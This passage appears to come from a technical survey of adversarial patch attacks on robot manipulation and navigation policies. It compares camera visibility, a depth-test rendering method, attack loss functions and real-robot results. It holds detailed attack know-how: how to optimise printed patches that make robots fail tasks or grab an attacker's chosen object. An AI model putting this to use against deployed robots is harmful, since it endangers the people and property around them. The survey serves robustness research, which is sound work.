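How often each camera sees something also depends on where it is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, measured this in seven simulated LIBERO tasks, counting an object as visible if it filled at least 20 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. The object the robot had to move was visible to both cameras in 93% of the recorded frames during the approach, 83% during the grasp and 90% while the robot carried it.

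They also placed other objects at random positions at least 8 cm from anything the task needed. These objects appeared in the third-person camera's view in 70% of records, but in the wrist camera's view in only 16.5%. The figures are rough because one task's measurement was zero and they could not establish why. Even so, a patch at a random spot on the table is probably outside the wrist camera's view for most of a task, while a patch under the target object comes into view on almost every approach.

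### How much a policy depends on each view

To measure each camera's contribution, Jiang and colleagues blacked out one camera's image for a whole rollout and left the other unchanged. They tested small diffusion policies, each with one third-person and one wrist camera. In 49 policies trained on scenes of varied appearance, losing the wrist image lowered the success rate by 56.2 percentage points (90% interval 43.7 to 65.7), and losing the third-person image lowered it by 15.3 points (10.7 to 19.9). In 35 policies trained without the added variety, the drops were 54.9 and 26.7 points, respectively.

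The policies were not trained on black images, so part of the 56-point loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A gentler test also showed strong dependence on the wrist view. The group changed only the target object's position in the wrist image, drawing it 10 cm from where it really was. Success fell by an estimated 33.3 points on average. It fell from 82% to 2% in a task with two items to put in a basket, but did not fall in a task with a bowl on a stove.

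These were small networks trained from scratch in simulation, and the group chose the seven tasks because an early policy succeeded at them 40% to 90% of the time. A large VLA model might rely on its cameras differently. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, π0.5, in simulation. They attacked it with a 60 by 40 cm tablecloth under the objects, printed with a pattern they had optimised on OpenVLA-OFT. In each rollout, the program could show one camera the optimised cloth and the other a plain one.

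| Camera that saw the optimised pattern | Successes in 100 rollouts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 98 |
| Third-person only | 88 |
| Wrist only | 75 |
| Both | 34 |

The robot could often finish the task when one camera's view was free of the pattern. The pattern lowered the success rate by 10 points when it appeared only in the third-person view, 23 points when it appeared only in the wrist view, and 64 points when it appeared in both. In 38 of the 98 rollouts that succeeded with a plain cloth, the robot also succeeded with the pattern in either view alone and failed only with it in both.

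Hiding the pattern from one camera therefore removed between 64% and 84% of the damage. An arm that blocks one camera for a second or two would probably remove much less, because here the pattern was missing from that camera's images for the whole rollout. In this group of tasks, the cloth typically filled 34% of the wrist image and 12% of the third-person image, which may explain part of the difference between the two cameras' results.

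In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of attacks on VLA models, the wrist cameras also mattered more, accounting for drops in success of 16% to 21%, compared with 12% to 15% for the top camera. But each extra camera that saw the adversarial object added less damage than the one before. Success fell by 14% to 19% with one camera, 25% to 31% with two and 31% to 40% with three. How strongly one clean view protects a robot may therefore depend on the policy and the attack.

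### Comparing depths pixel by pixel

An attacker who wants a patch to cope with being partly hidden has to show the optimiser images in which it is partly hidden. *One Patch, Many Policies* does this with a depth test, a standard technique in computer graphics. For each recorded moment of a task, the program does the following:

1. It renders the scene without the patch from each camera. It stores the colour image $I_v$ and a depth image $z_{s,v}$, which holds the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel. The letter $v$ stands for the camera.
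2. It projects the patch into each view, which gives the patch's outline and the colour $W_v$ that the patch would have at every pixel inside it.
3. It computes how far away the patch's surface would be at each of those pixels, $z_{p,v}$.
4. It compares the two distances and sets a visibility mask, $M_v$, to 1 where the patch is nearer and to 0 elsewhere:

$$M_v(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_{p,v}(x) \le z_{s,v}(x) + \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

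5. It builds the final image from the nearer surface at every pixel:

$$\tilde{I}_v(x) = (1 - M_v(x))\, I_v(x) + M_v(x)\, W_v(x)$$

Suppose the camera is 40 cm above the table and one of the robot's fingers is 10 cm above the table. At a pixel that shows the finger, the scene's depth is 30 cm and the patch's is 40 cm, so the program keeps the finger. At a pixel that shows bare table, both depths are 40 cm, and the program draws the patch.

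The tolerance $\delta$ is needed because the patch and the table lie at almost the same distance, so tiny rounding errors could otherwise make the table show through the patch in places. But a tolerance as large as 1 cm would make the program paint the patch over any object less than 1 cm thick that lies on it.

The same mask controls the gradient. For a patch pixel $q$ and a quantity $f$ that the attacker wants to increase,

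$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_q} = \sum_v \sum_x M_v(x)\, w_v(x,q)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{I}_v(x)}$$

where $w_v(x,q)$ is the share that patch pixel $q$ contributes to the patch's colour at camera pixel $x$. Where the mask is 0, the camera pixel adds nothing to the sum. A patch pixel that the can hides from the wrist camera still learns from the third-person image. A patch pixel that neither camera ever sees keeps its random starting colour. Over many recorded moments, the optimiser therefore puts the useful pattern where the cameras most often see it.

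The calculation treats the mask as fixed, even though the patch may cause the arm to cover or uncover it. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem with the loss that keeps their object in view.

The depth test also needs information that an outsider would not normally have. The attacker in *One Patch, Many Policies* takes the depth images, camera parameters and object positions from the simulator. For a real robot, the attacker would have to measure them or build a 3D model of the scene.

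### How pasting overstates an attack

Many attacks skip the depth test and paste the patch on top of everything, which amounts to setting $M_v$ to 1 at every pixel inside the patch. *When Robots Obey the Patch*, for example, renders the patch onto the camera frame with a new random position, rotation and skew at each time step. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at a fixed image position in both the third-person and the wrist view. They state that the physical projection of a printed patch is outside their study's scope.

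When an evaluation pastes the patch in digitally, it appears in every wrist image of the task, including those taken during the grasp. A real sheet on the table may appear in only a small share of them.

A pasted patch can also cover things that a sheet lying on the table could not. With the wrist camera 25 cm above the table and the 60-degree field of view used earlier, a real 10 cm sheet under the can would fill about 400 pixels, in four corners around the can. A patch pasted in the same place would fill about 6,000 pixels and cover 87% of the can's lid. The robot would then have trouble grasping the can whatever colours the patch had.

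As a control, an unoptimised patch pasted the same way measures the harm from covering part of the scene. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a random pasted patch cut the success rate of the original OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks from 54.2% to 24.2%. On OpenVLA-OFT, the same kind of control cut it from 91% to 80%. Subtracting this harm from the optimised patch's effect does not correct for the policy seeing the optimised pattern in every frame.

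A pasted patch can be weaker than a physical one, because it is usually small. Liu and colleagues compared their cloth with pasted patches that covered roughly 5% of the image. With the stronger kind of pasted patch, the success rate was 49% for π0 and 68% for π0.5. With the cloth, which often filled a third of the wrist image, the rates were 13% and 49%. With random pasted patches, they were 73% and 87%. The cloth differed from the patches in size, position and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pasting. Isolating it would require testing one pattern at one size and position, first pasted and then with the depth test.

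### A 25 cm sheet under the target object

*One Patch, Many Policies* presents the object-associated patch attack (OAPA). The patch is a 25 cm square divided into a 50 by 50 grid of coloured 5 mm squares. The program places it beneath the first movable object that the instruction names, at the object's position in a reference starting state, and leaves it there for the whole rollout.

The attacker has the weights of one policy, FastWAM. This is a world action model, a policy built on a network that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The optimiser pushes FastWAM's internal state, just before the network turns it into actions, as far as possible from its value without the patch. If $H_c$ is that state for the clean images and $H_p$ for the patched ones, the two versions of the attack maximise

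$$D_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\lVert H_p - H_c \rVert}{\lVert H_c \rVert} \qquad \text{or} \qquad D_{\text{cos}} = 1 - \cos(H_p, H_c)$$

The RMS distance grows when the state changes in size or direction, while the cosine distance measures only direction. Neither is defined by a specific wrong action, so one patch can work against tasks that need different movements.

Each of the 8,000 updates uses one recorded moment from each of the ten long tasks in LIBERO-Long. That makes 80,000 moments in all, each with images from both cameras.

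In the tests, the simulator's renderer replaces the attacker's program and handles perspective and occlusion. The same patches were also tested, without further optimisation, on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Each figure below is a success rate over 400 rollouts, 100 from each of the four LIBERO groups.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | OAPA, RMS | OAPA, cosine |
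|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (attacked with its weights) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

On FastWAM, the random patch caused more than half of the total drop. Optimisation added 27 to 30 points to the drop, compared with 37 to 56 points on the four policies whose weights the attacker did not have, although an attack normally works best on the network it was built for. Any strange sheet under the object seems to have disrupted FastWAM easily, so optimisation had less to add.

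The averages also hide large differences between groups of tasks. The next table averages the five policies.

| Group of tasks | No patch | Random patch | OAPA, RMS | OAPA, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (used for optimisation) | 92% | 61% | 11% | 11% |
| Object | 99% | 90% | 19% | 17% |
| Goal | 97% | 88% | 59% | 56% |
| Spatial | 98% | 84% | 64% | 62% |

The attack transferred well to the Object tasks but only moderately to Goal and Spatial. On the Spatial tasks, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of rollouts with the random patch and in 58% and 49% with the two optimised patches, so optimisation added little or nothing.

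Occlusion might be part of the reason. In the Spatial tasks the robot moves a bowl, which starts in a drawer in one task and on a stove in another, and the furniture could hide much of a 25 cm sheet. This is a guess, because the paper's main text doesn't give the visible area of the patch for each group.

### Where the sheet lies

The optimised patches did far less harm when placed away from the target object, at the lower left, centre or lower right of the third-person view. FastWAM's success rate was between 73% and 86% with optimised patches at these spots, but 62% with a random patch under the object. For this policy, the patch's position mattered at least as much as its pattern.

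The exception was π0, which succeeded in only about 50% of rollouts with the patch in the centre of the table. The main text reports no results for a random patch at the three spots, so it is unclear how much of the drop in success came from the patch's pattern.

The visibility figures from Jiang and colleagues support the explanation that the wrist camera seldom sees such spots. A patch there mostly affects the robot through the third-person camera, and attacks through that camera also did the least damage in the tablecloth experiment.

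A further test moved the patch during evaluation from the first object to the second. Six of the LIBERO-Long tasks have two objects for the robot to move, and each patch was tested in 60 rollouts on each of the five policies. With the patch under the second object, the robots completed the whole task in 10 of 300 rollouts for the RMS patch and 7 of 300 for the cosine patch.

In the failed rollouts, the robot still handled the first object correctly 87% of the time with the RMS patch and 90% of the time with the cosine patch. Videos showed that the failures came mainly at the second object. An attacker can therefore choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving the same printed sheet, though this still makes the task fail rather than redirecting the robot.

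The robot usually finished with the first object, even though the third-person camera could presumably see the sheet under the second for much of that time. This fits the idea that the patch has most of its effect once the hand brings the wrist camera over it. But π0 finished with the first object in only 63% to 69% of its failures, so distant patches may affect some policies.

This test has no random-patch control. A random patch under the first object cut success on the long tasks to 61% on average, so a plain sheet under the second object would probably cause many failures too. But those failures are unlikely to explain a success rate of 2% to 3%.

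### What the depth test added to OAPA

The main text of *One Patch, Many Policies* reports no version of the attack without the depth test, so how much of the result depends on that test is unknown. The comparisons with other attacks don't settle this, because those attacks also use different losses from OAPA and the main text doesn't state whether they kept their own way of pasting the patch. Under the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised again on FastWAM and printed on the same 25 cm sheet, the five policies had an average success rate of 64%. The average was 46% under the best rival method and 37% to 38% under OAPA.

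The calculation with the can suggests that an object standing on a sheet this large hides little of it. The depth test may therefore matter less for hiding part of the patch than for keeping the object visible in the training images. Without the test, the patch would be painted over the can, and the optimiser would train on scenes in which the robot's target had vanished. For a 10 cm patch, both effects would be large.

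All the training images come from demonstrations in which the robot does the task correctly with no patch present, so in training the hand covers the patch as it would in a successful grasp. Once the patch works, the hand may hover beside the object or come down in the wrong place, and the cameras then see different parts of the patch than in training.

### Patterns that work when only part of them shows

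An attacker can also make the patch less dependent on any one part of the pattern being visible. At each optimisation update, Liu and colleagues randomly rotated, mirrored and shifted the pattern on the cloth, making the same change in both camera views. The cloth stayed in place, and a mask kept the robot and objects in front of it. A given spot on the table therefore showed a different part of the pattern each time, so the pattern had to work whichever part was visible.

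They ran the same optimisation with and without these random changes and tested both cloths on policies they had not used for the optimisation. The table shows success rates averaged over the four LIBERO groups.

| Cloth | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random pattern of matching strength | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| Optimised, pattern fixed on the cloth | 39.75% | 80.5% |
| Optimised, pattern turned, mirrored and shifted | 13.25% | 49.0% |

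Against π0.5, the pattern that stayed fixed during optimisation did only slightly better than a random one. Randomly changing the pattern during optimisation made the attack stronger in all eight combinations of policy and task group. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shifting, partly hidden areas that the cameras see. The changes may also have helped the pattern transfer to new policies in general, as variety during optimisation often does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a test that covered a known share of the cloth would help.

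The closest thing to a test of a partly hidden patch is by Lee and colleagues. Their textured object still drew the real robot in 24 of 60 trials when 40% to 70% of the object was hidden.

### When the patch disappears halfway through

A patch may already have disrupted the robot's task before anything hides it. Wu and colleagues measured how often OpenVLA-OFT could still complete its task after a patch was removed. In simulation, they saved the scene's state at chosen moments, removed the patch from both camera views, and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps left.

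Time zero is the moment the patch begins to change the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch does. Each chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 seconds. The comparison includes only rollouts that the robot would have completed from that moment without a patch.

| Patch removed | Long tasks: optimised patch | Long tasks: random patch | Goal tasks: optimised patch | Goal tasks: random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
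| At onset | 77.9% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 100% |
| After 1 chunk (0.4 s) | 70.7% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| After 2 chunks (0.8 s) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 96.7% |
| After 5 chunks (2 s) | 36.2% | 95.7% | 39.3% | 93.3% |

If an arm covers the patch within about half a second, most robots recover. After two seconds of exposure, more than 60% fail even though the patch is no longer visible. The size of the movement errors alone doesn't explain these failures. When the robot's actions were pushed off course by the same amount, 89.9% of rollouts on the long tasks still succeeded after five chunks if the pushes were in random directions, and 87.0% did if the direction stayed the same.

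The two-second figure can't be applied directly to a printed patch. The experiment removed the patch from both camera views at once and never restored it, whereas a real arm usually hides it from only one camera, and the patch may reappear when the arm moves away. The pasted patch was also in both images from the start, but a printed sheet under an object enters the wrist camera's view only as the hand approaches.

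Every failed rollout ended because time ran out. The robot had not knocked anything out of reach in any of them, so it might recover more often with a longer time limit.

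## Does fooling single frames derail a whole task?

A patch that changes the policy's output on only one image in ten can ruin a robot's task, even though another patch that changes it on nine in ten can leave the task intact. Each call to the policy is one pass of the network from camera images to actions. The outcome depends on what the robot does between calls and on how many calls the attacker has to control.

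### Ten calls in a row, or one bad call in ten

Suppose an attacker wants the arm to pick up a different object, and the patch must hold the policy's output on ten consecutive calls to bring the hand there. If it holds each call with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it holds all ten with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now suppose the attacker only wants the task to fail, and one fatal error in ten calls, such as knocking the can over, is enough. If each call has a 0.1 probability of such an error, the probability of at least one is

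$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A patch that works on 90% of calls redirects about a third of rollouts, while one that works on 10% of calls makes about two thirds of rollouts fail.

Policies differ in how many calls they make during a task. LIBERO's long tasks allow up to 520 steps. OpenVLA predicts one action per call, so it may make 520 calls, while OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight actions per call and makes at most 65. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, OpenVLA would fail more than 99% of rollouts that used every step, and OpenVLA-OFT would fail 48%. The real gap is probably smaller, because each corrupted OpenVLA-OFT call affects eight actions and is more likely to be fatal.

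Researchers who attack self-driving cars encountered this problem earlier. *SoK* (2022), a review of that field, reports that attacks on camera-based detectors can succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting object tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame. Of the works it covers, 74.6% tested only single components. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) ran representative earlier attacks in a closed loop, in which the car's movements change what it sees next, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation. The paper attributes this to the attacks ignoring the rest of the driving system. Its own attack, which models that system, did much better.

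Some evaluations still score patches frame by frame. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches changed the output of driving models in the intended direction in 78.5% to 89.1% of the frames of recorded runs at a crosswalk. This score measures how often the patch worked, but not which frames it missed. Missing a tenth of the frames may not matter if they are scattered over the run, but missing the same number in a row just before the crosswalk might let the car brake.

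### Why one call affects the next

The two calculations assumed independent calls, but consecutive images are nearly alike, so a patch that works on one will usually work on the next. Wu and colleagues compared the errors at consecutive calls using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the errors point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 for the optimised patch and 0.37 for a random one on LIBERO's long tasks, and 0.70 and 0.24 on its Goal tasks.

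Such persistence changes the outcome even when the success rate per call stays the same. The middle row below assumes that a call that goes well for the attacker (redirection) or for the robot (disruption) has a 97% chance of being followed by another such call.

| How calls are related | Redirection: all ten calls held, 90% each | Disruption: at least one fatal error, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
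| Strongly persistent | 68% | 32% |
| All ten calls alike | 90% | 10% |

Persistence helps an attacker who must hold the robot for a long time, and hurts one who is waiting for a single lucky error.

It also lets small errors add up. If every call pushes the hand 1 cm off course in the same direction, the hand is 10 cm off after ten calls, compared with typically about 3 cm if the directions are random. The constant pushes that Wu and colleagues used as a control did far less harm than the patch, so direction is not the whole explanation.

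*BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on world action models, gives an example of such drift. As the run went on, the attacked robot knocked over nearby objects, failed to get a stable grip on the second object of its task, and finally failed the task, though it did not start moving at random. Across the dataset, failed rollouts had accumulated much larger action shifts than successful ones. Part of that difference may arise because failed rollouts often run until the time limit, so their shifts are summed over more model calls. The attack also computes new changes to the image at every call, which a printed patch cannot do.

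The robot's movement also affects how likely the patch is to work on the next call. The robot can move its wrist camera closer to the patch, which the KAIST group's targeted loss encourages, or move so that the patch is out of view.

Once the patch is out of view, the policy acts on clean images again. It usually has no record of the attack beyond the last image or two, so it behaves as if someone had placed the hand and the objects where they now are. If that arrangement resembles its training demonstrations, it can continue the task. If the hand is somewhere no demonstration covered, or has pushed an object aside, clean images may not be enough for the policy to recover.

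Policies differ in how well they recover once the patch is removed. When Wu and colleagues removed it as soon as it began to take effect, OpenVLA-OFT usually recovered, but the original OpenVLA completed only 10 of 34 rollouts on the long tasks. When they left the patch in place for two more seconds, OpenVLA completed 1 of 33. With a random patch, it completed 19 of 34 and 14 of 33 respectively, which suggests it recovers poorly from disturbances in general. Under the optimised patch, OpenVLA-OFT's hand touched things in the scene for an average of 8.9 steps, compared with 3.9 under a random patch and 0.5 with none.

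### Patches with good scores and poor results

Even a correct direction on almost every call may not be enough. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, present an attack called TAKO, whose patches push a diffusion policy's planned movement in a chosen direction. One test task is PushT, in which a simulated disc pushes a T-shaped block around a workspace 512 pixels wide. A person tried to steer the disc with patches of three sizes, pasted into images 96 pixels wide:

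| Patch | Images with a push in the right direction | Average push | Result for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 79% | 37 pixels | could not steer the disc |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 94% | 93 pixels | could steer it, but moving the block was difficult |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 98% | 146 pixels | could steer it and move the block |

In a separate test, a 32-pixel patch in the top left corner pushed in the right direction on 89% of images, but by only 6 pixels on average. A patch of the same size in the centre did so on 93% of images, with an average push of 97 pixels. Measured by direction alone, the two patches would score almost equally.

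A larger error on each call doesn't guarantee more failures either. *ExecGap* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch designed to make a VLA model command movements that the arm is badly placed to carry out, because its joints produce little movement in that direction or its motors are weak there. The patch produced a larger angle between the commanded and actual movement than three older attacks in all eight combinations of two policies (OpenVLA-OFT and π0) and four LIBERO task groups, but it produced the lowest task success rate in only one. On OpenVLA-OFT's Object tasks, for example, the older attacks produced average angles of 22.1 to 24.5 degrees and success rates of 68.2% to 71.2%, while the new patch produced an average angle of 26.7 degrees and a success rate of 72.4%. With 500 rollouts per figure, these success rates are too close to rank the attacks.

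### Training on images that the robot will not see

EOT can average gradients over sampled views because the distribution of views doesn't depend on the patch. That holds for photographs, but a patch that works on a robot changes where the robot goes. In simplified form, an attacker who uses recorded images solves the first of these problems, while the robot's behaviour depends on the second:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[\ell(\delta; o)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_\delta}\big[\ell(\delta; o)\big]$$

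Here $o$ is an image, $\ell$ is the attacker's loss, $D$ is the set of images from undisturbed runs, and $D_\delta$ is the set the robot sees when the patch $\delta$ is present. The better the patch works, the further $D_\delta$ moves from $D$.

In one scene, Ye and colleagues compared their attack, TRACO, with three others that had learned from recorded images. The other three matched the target actions on the recorded images more closely than TRACO did, but they failed when the robot ran, while TRACO succeeded.

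Redirecting a robot is harder than disrupting it. To make the robot pick up a watch, for example, an attacker needs the right action from every new position, whereas almost any wrong action from almost any position can make it fail.

Three attacks from 2026 deal with the problem in different ways:

| Attack | Images used to optimise the patch | Goal | What corrects the robot's drift |
|---|---|---|---|
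| TRACO (Ye and colleagues) | those the robot reaches under the current patch, renewed every round | make the robot complete another task | new target actions in every round |
| Partially observable attack (Wang and colleagues, 2026) | the first 10 to 40 of an undisturbed run | make the task fail | nothing |
| TAKO (Yin and colleagues) | random frames from many demonstrations | drive the robot wherever the attacker likes | a person who switches between patches |

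For a defender, using images from disturbed runs isn't always worth the effort. Wu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT to resist patches. Training on states reached under attack raised success on the long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4% when the retrained policy took over after one chunk. Training on ordinary demonstration images with the patch pasted in gave 48.7%, which was not measurably different.

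### TRACO: new targets for every position the robot reaches

TRACO needs the policy's weights, a source instruction that the user will give, such as "pick up the bee", and a target instruction, such as "pick up the watch". One round works as follows:

1. The program runs the robot with the current patch and the user's instruction, and records the positions that it reaches.
2. It selects some of these positions. For each one, it gives the same policy the image without the patch, together with the attacker's instruction. The answer is what the policy would do from there if the user had asked for the watch.
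3. It adjusts the patch so that the patched image and the user's instruction produce that same answer.
4. It runs the robot again with the new patch. The old positions and targets are discarded.

Step 2 relies on a measure of progress. The program compares the path of the hand with a successful run of the attacker's task, at fixed checkpoints. The frontier is the last checkpoint before the hand first strays more than 4 cm from that run. The loss combines the average mismatch at the frontier, $\bar\ell_F$, with the average mismatch at the checkpoints before it, $\bar\ell_P$:

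$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar\ell_F^{\,2} + \bar\ell_P^{\,2}\big)$$

The gradient of a squared mismatch is proportional to the mismatch. If the mismatch is 0.4 at the frontier, where the robot got stuck, and 0.2 before it, the frontier gets twice the weight. The update therefore concentrates on the frontier while preserving the robot's ability to reach it.

Ye and colleagues compared TRACO with an older attack that matches fixed target actions from recorded runs. They tested both in simulation on five policies, with five pairs of source and target tasks. The table gives redirection rates on layouts that neither attack had trained on, and each rate comes from 250 rollouts. The patches covered about 3.5% of the image. The other type of perturbation changed every pixel slightly, so an attacker would need control of the camera stream to use it.

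| Policy | Patch, fixed targets | Patch, TRACO | Whole image, fixed targets | Whole image, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.0% | 67.2% | 45.6% | 79.6% |
| GR00T | 39.6% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 93.6% |
| LangForce | 68.8% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| FAST | 45.2% | 51.6% | 8.8% | 45.2% |
| OFT | 23.2% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 79.6% |
| Mean | 46.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 75.9% |

Random noise never redirected the robot on these layouts. TRACO raised the average by 33 points for whole-image changes but by only 4 for patches, and it did not help against two of the five policies. A small patch may be too weak to produce the right action, in which case a better target doesn't help. The patch version of TRACO also made at most 1,000 updates, compared with 8,000 for the older attack, so more updates might have widened the gap.

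For patches against PI, renewing the targets raised the redirection rate by about 13 points, and choosing them by progress added another 5. In tests with whole-image changes, Ye and colleagues also kept the positions from earlier rounds, as is common when training robots by imitation. This lowered the rate from 54.8% to 30.0%, probably because the current perturbation no longer led the robot to the old positions.

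The attack needed about 50 rollouts per task, so the attacker must have a simulator or a similar robot. It also works only if the policy can carry out the attacker's task from the positions the robot reaches. When Ye and colleagues combined TRACO with *TRAP* to attack InstructVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning, rewording the user's instruction cut the redirection rate on new layouts from 53.6% to 17.2%. The rewording could be as small as changing "pick orange" to "Grasp and lift the orange".

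The real SO-101 arm could do the attacker's task, picking up the watch in 14 of 15 trials when asked to. When the user asked for the toy bee, TRACO's printed patch made the arm pick up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, and the older attack's patch did so in 4 of 15. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at roughly 30% to 75% for TRACO and 11% to 52% for the older attack. If the two patches were equally effective, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take around 50 trials per patch.

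### A patch made from the start of a run

The 2026 attack by Wang and colleagues uses far less data. The attacker sees only the first $K$ images of an undisturbed run, with the robot's positions and actions, and makes one patch for the rest of it. The program first finds the small square of the last image that the policy's attention links most strongly to the words of the instruction, and puts the patch there. It then samples 100 directions in which the hand might move next and picks the one that would bend its path most sharply. The patch's colours minimise

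$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \sum_{n} d_{n,t}^{\,2} \;-\; 12 \sum_{t=1}^{K} \cos(\hat{\mathbf{a}}_t, \mathbf{d}^*)$$

where $d_{n,t}$ is how far the patch moves the policy's attention for the noun $n$ in image $t$, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_t$ is the direction in which the policy now wants to move, and $\mathbf{d}^*$ is the chosen direction.

This method aims to cause a sharp turn, which is harmful from most positions, so it doesn't need to predict which images the robot will see after the patch takes effect. The table compares OpenVLA's failure rates under this attack and three older attacks restricted to the same images, averaged over the four LIBERO groups.

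| Images seen by the attacker | New attack | Three older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 24% to 34% |
| 20 | 73% | 42% to 43% |
| 30 | 81% | 55% to 59% |
| 40 | 81% | 55% to 56% |

Tang and colleagues confirmed that those older attacks made OpenVLA fail nearly every rollout when the attacks could use whole runs. The small number of images probably doesn't fully explain why they did worse here, because they were also limited to the 50 optimisation steps that the new attack used.

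The failure rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. Under one of the older attacks, the reported rate is 12.0% on the long tasks with 10 images, although OpenVLA fails about half of those tasks with no patch. The most likely explanation is that the figures cover only rollouts that succeed without a patch, but the paper defines them as one minus the success rate under attack. The paper also reports no test with a random patch.

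Some robots recovered, but slowly. On the Spatial tasks with 10 images, 33.4% of rollouts failed. A second score, which also gives the attack partial credit for delay, was 67.6%, so the successful rollouts used about half of their spare time on average. Wang and colleagues explain that the movements in these tasks are short and tightly constrained, so the robot can correct small errors before the end.

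An attacker could not realistically watch a robot start a task and then make a printed patch in time to disrupt that run. The thirty images from the start of a run cover only 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual 20 steps per second, and computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, before any printing. In practice, the images would have to come from an earlier run of the same task.

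In the printed test, an 18 cm patch stood on a rigid support, roughly facing a fixed overhead camera, while OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE arm. Success fell from 36 of 50 trials to 6 for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 29 of 50 to 4 for moving a toy tiger between bowls. These drops are far too large to be chance, but the test had no printed random patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much the optimised pattern contributed. The patch also kept the same size and angle in every image, so the result shows that a short recording can be enough for a fixed camera, but it does not extend to a wrist camera.

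### TAKO: four patches and a human operator

Yin and colleagues sample many positions in advance and leave the correction of errors to a person. They make one patch for each of four directions. For a direction $c$, the loss is

$$L_c(\delta) = -\sigma_c \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat a_{t,c}(o, \delta)\right]$$

where $\hat a_{t,c}$ is the planned movement along the relevant axis at step $t$ of a chunk of $H$ actions, and $\sigma_c$ is +1 or −1 depending on which way the attacker wants to go. The set $D$ typically holds 1,000 random frames from the training demonstrations. Averaging over them makes a patch that pushes left from most positions, whatever the robot was doing. The loss contains no target path, so there is nothing to go out of date when the robot leaves the demonstrated route.

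The operator watches the robot and holds a key to insert one of the patches into the camera stream, or releases it to let the policy continue its own task. Four researchers each made ten attempts per task to bring the robot to a preset target that differed from the policy's own. The second column shows the range across three ways of generating the actions.

| Task | Images with a push in the right direction | Attempts that reached the attacker's target |
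|---|---|---|
| PushT | 98.5% to 99.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Simulated delivery drone | 99.5% to 100% | 40 of 40 |
| Simulated indoor navigation | 65.8% to 70.3% | 40 of 40 |
| Real robot in a corridor | 74.5% to 97.3% | 40 of 40 |

In the simulated navigation task, about a third of the calls did not push the robot the right way, but the operator could see the error and correct it. The perfect score therefore reflects both the patches and the operator's corrections. In a separate PushT test, the disc drifted steadily away from the intended straight line when the same patch stayed on for 150 steps, but the drift stayed small when a person could switch patches. Sampling many positions made each push reliable but did not stop the errors from adding up.

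Yin and colleagues also tried optimising a patch to reproduce the actions the policy would take if the target were elsewhere. This failed in all 40 attempts on every task. In PushT, the policy was trained with only one target position and made nearly the same movements wherever the target was. TRACO can use a similar method because its policies can follow instructions for more than one task.

The real robot was an iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled platform with a wide-angle camera on a mast. Its policy learned from 30 human-driven trips along an indoor corridor. It used only camera images and the robot's estimate of its own position, and planned new waypoints as the robot drove. Success in all 40 attempts would put the true success rate above about 91% if the attempts were independent, but all four operators were researchers using an interface built for the purpose.

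The camera moved with the robot, but a program added the patch to the middle of every image, so it never grew, tilted, blurred or left the view as a printed sheet would. It covered a quarter of the picture and changed each pixel there by at most a quarter of the brightness range. The paper's test of EOT found no benefit, but it varied only the random numbers from which the diffusion policy starts, not how the patch appeared to the camera. A printed version would need to have the same effect on the policy from every distance and angle, and someone would have to swap the sheets while the robot drove.

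## How much of the attack survives on a real robot, compared with a classifier?

In trials on real robot arms where researchers counted the results, optimised patterns sent the robot to the attacker's object 33% to 59% of the time and made it fail its own task 43% to 90% of the time. Most of these attacks succeeded more often in simulation. Athalye and colleagues printed two objects optimised to fool a still-image classifier, which gave the attacker's label to 82% of photographs of one and 59% of photographs of the other.

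The table compares these tests, with redirection rates listed first and failure rates below. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for small samples. They assume that trials are independent, but photographs of a single turtle are not independent trials.

| Test | Real camera | Real pattern | Real task | Outcome | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
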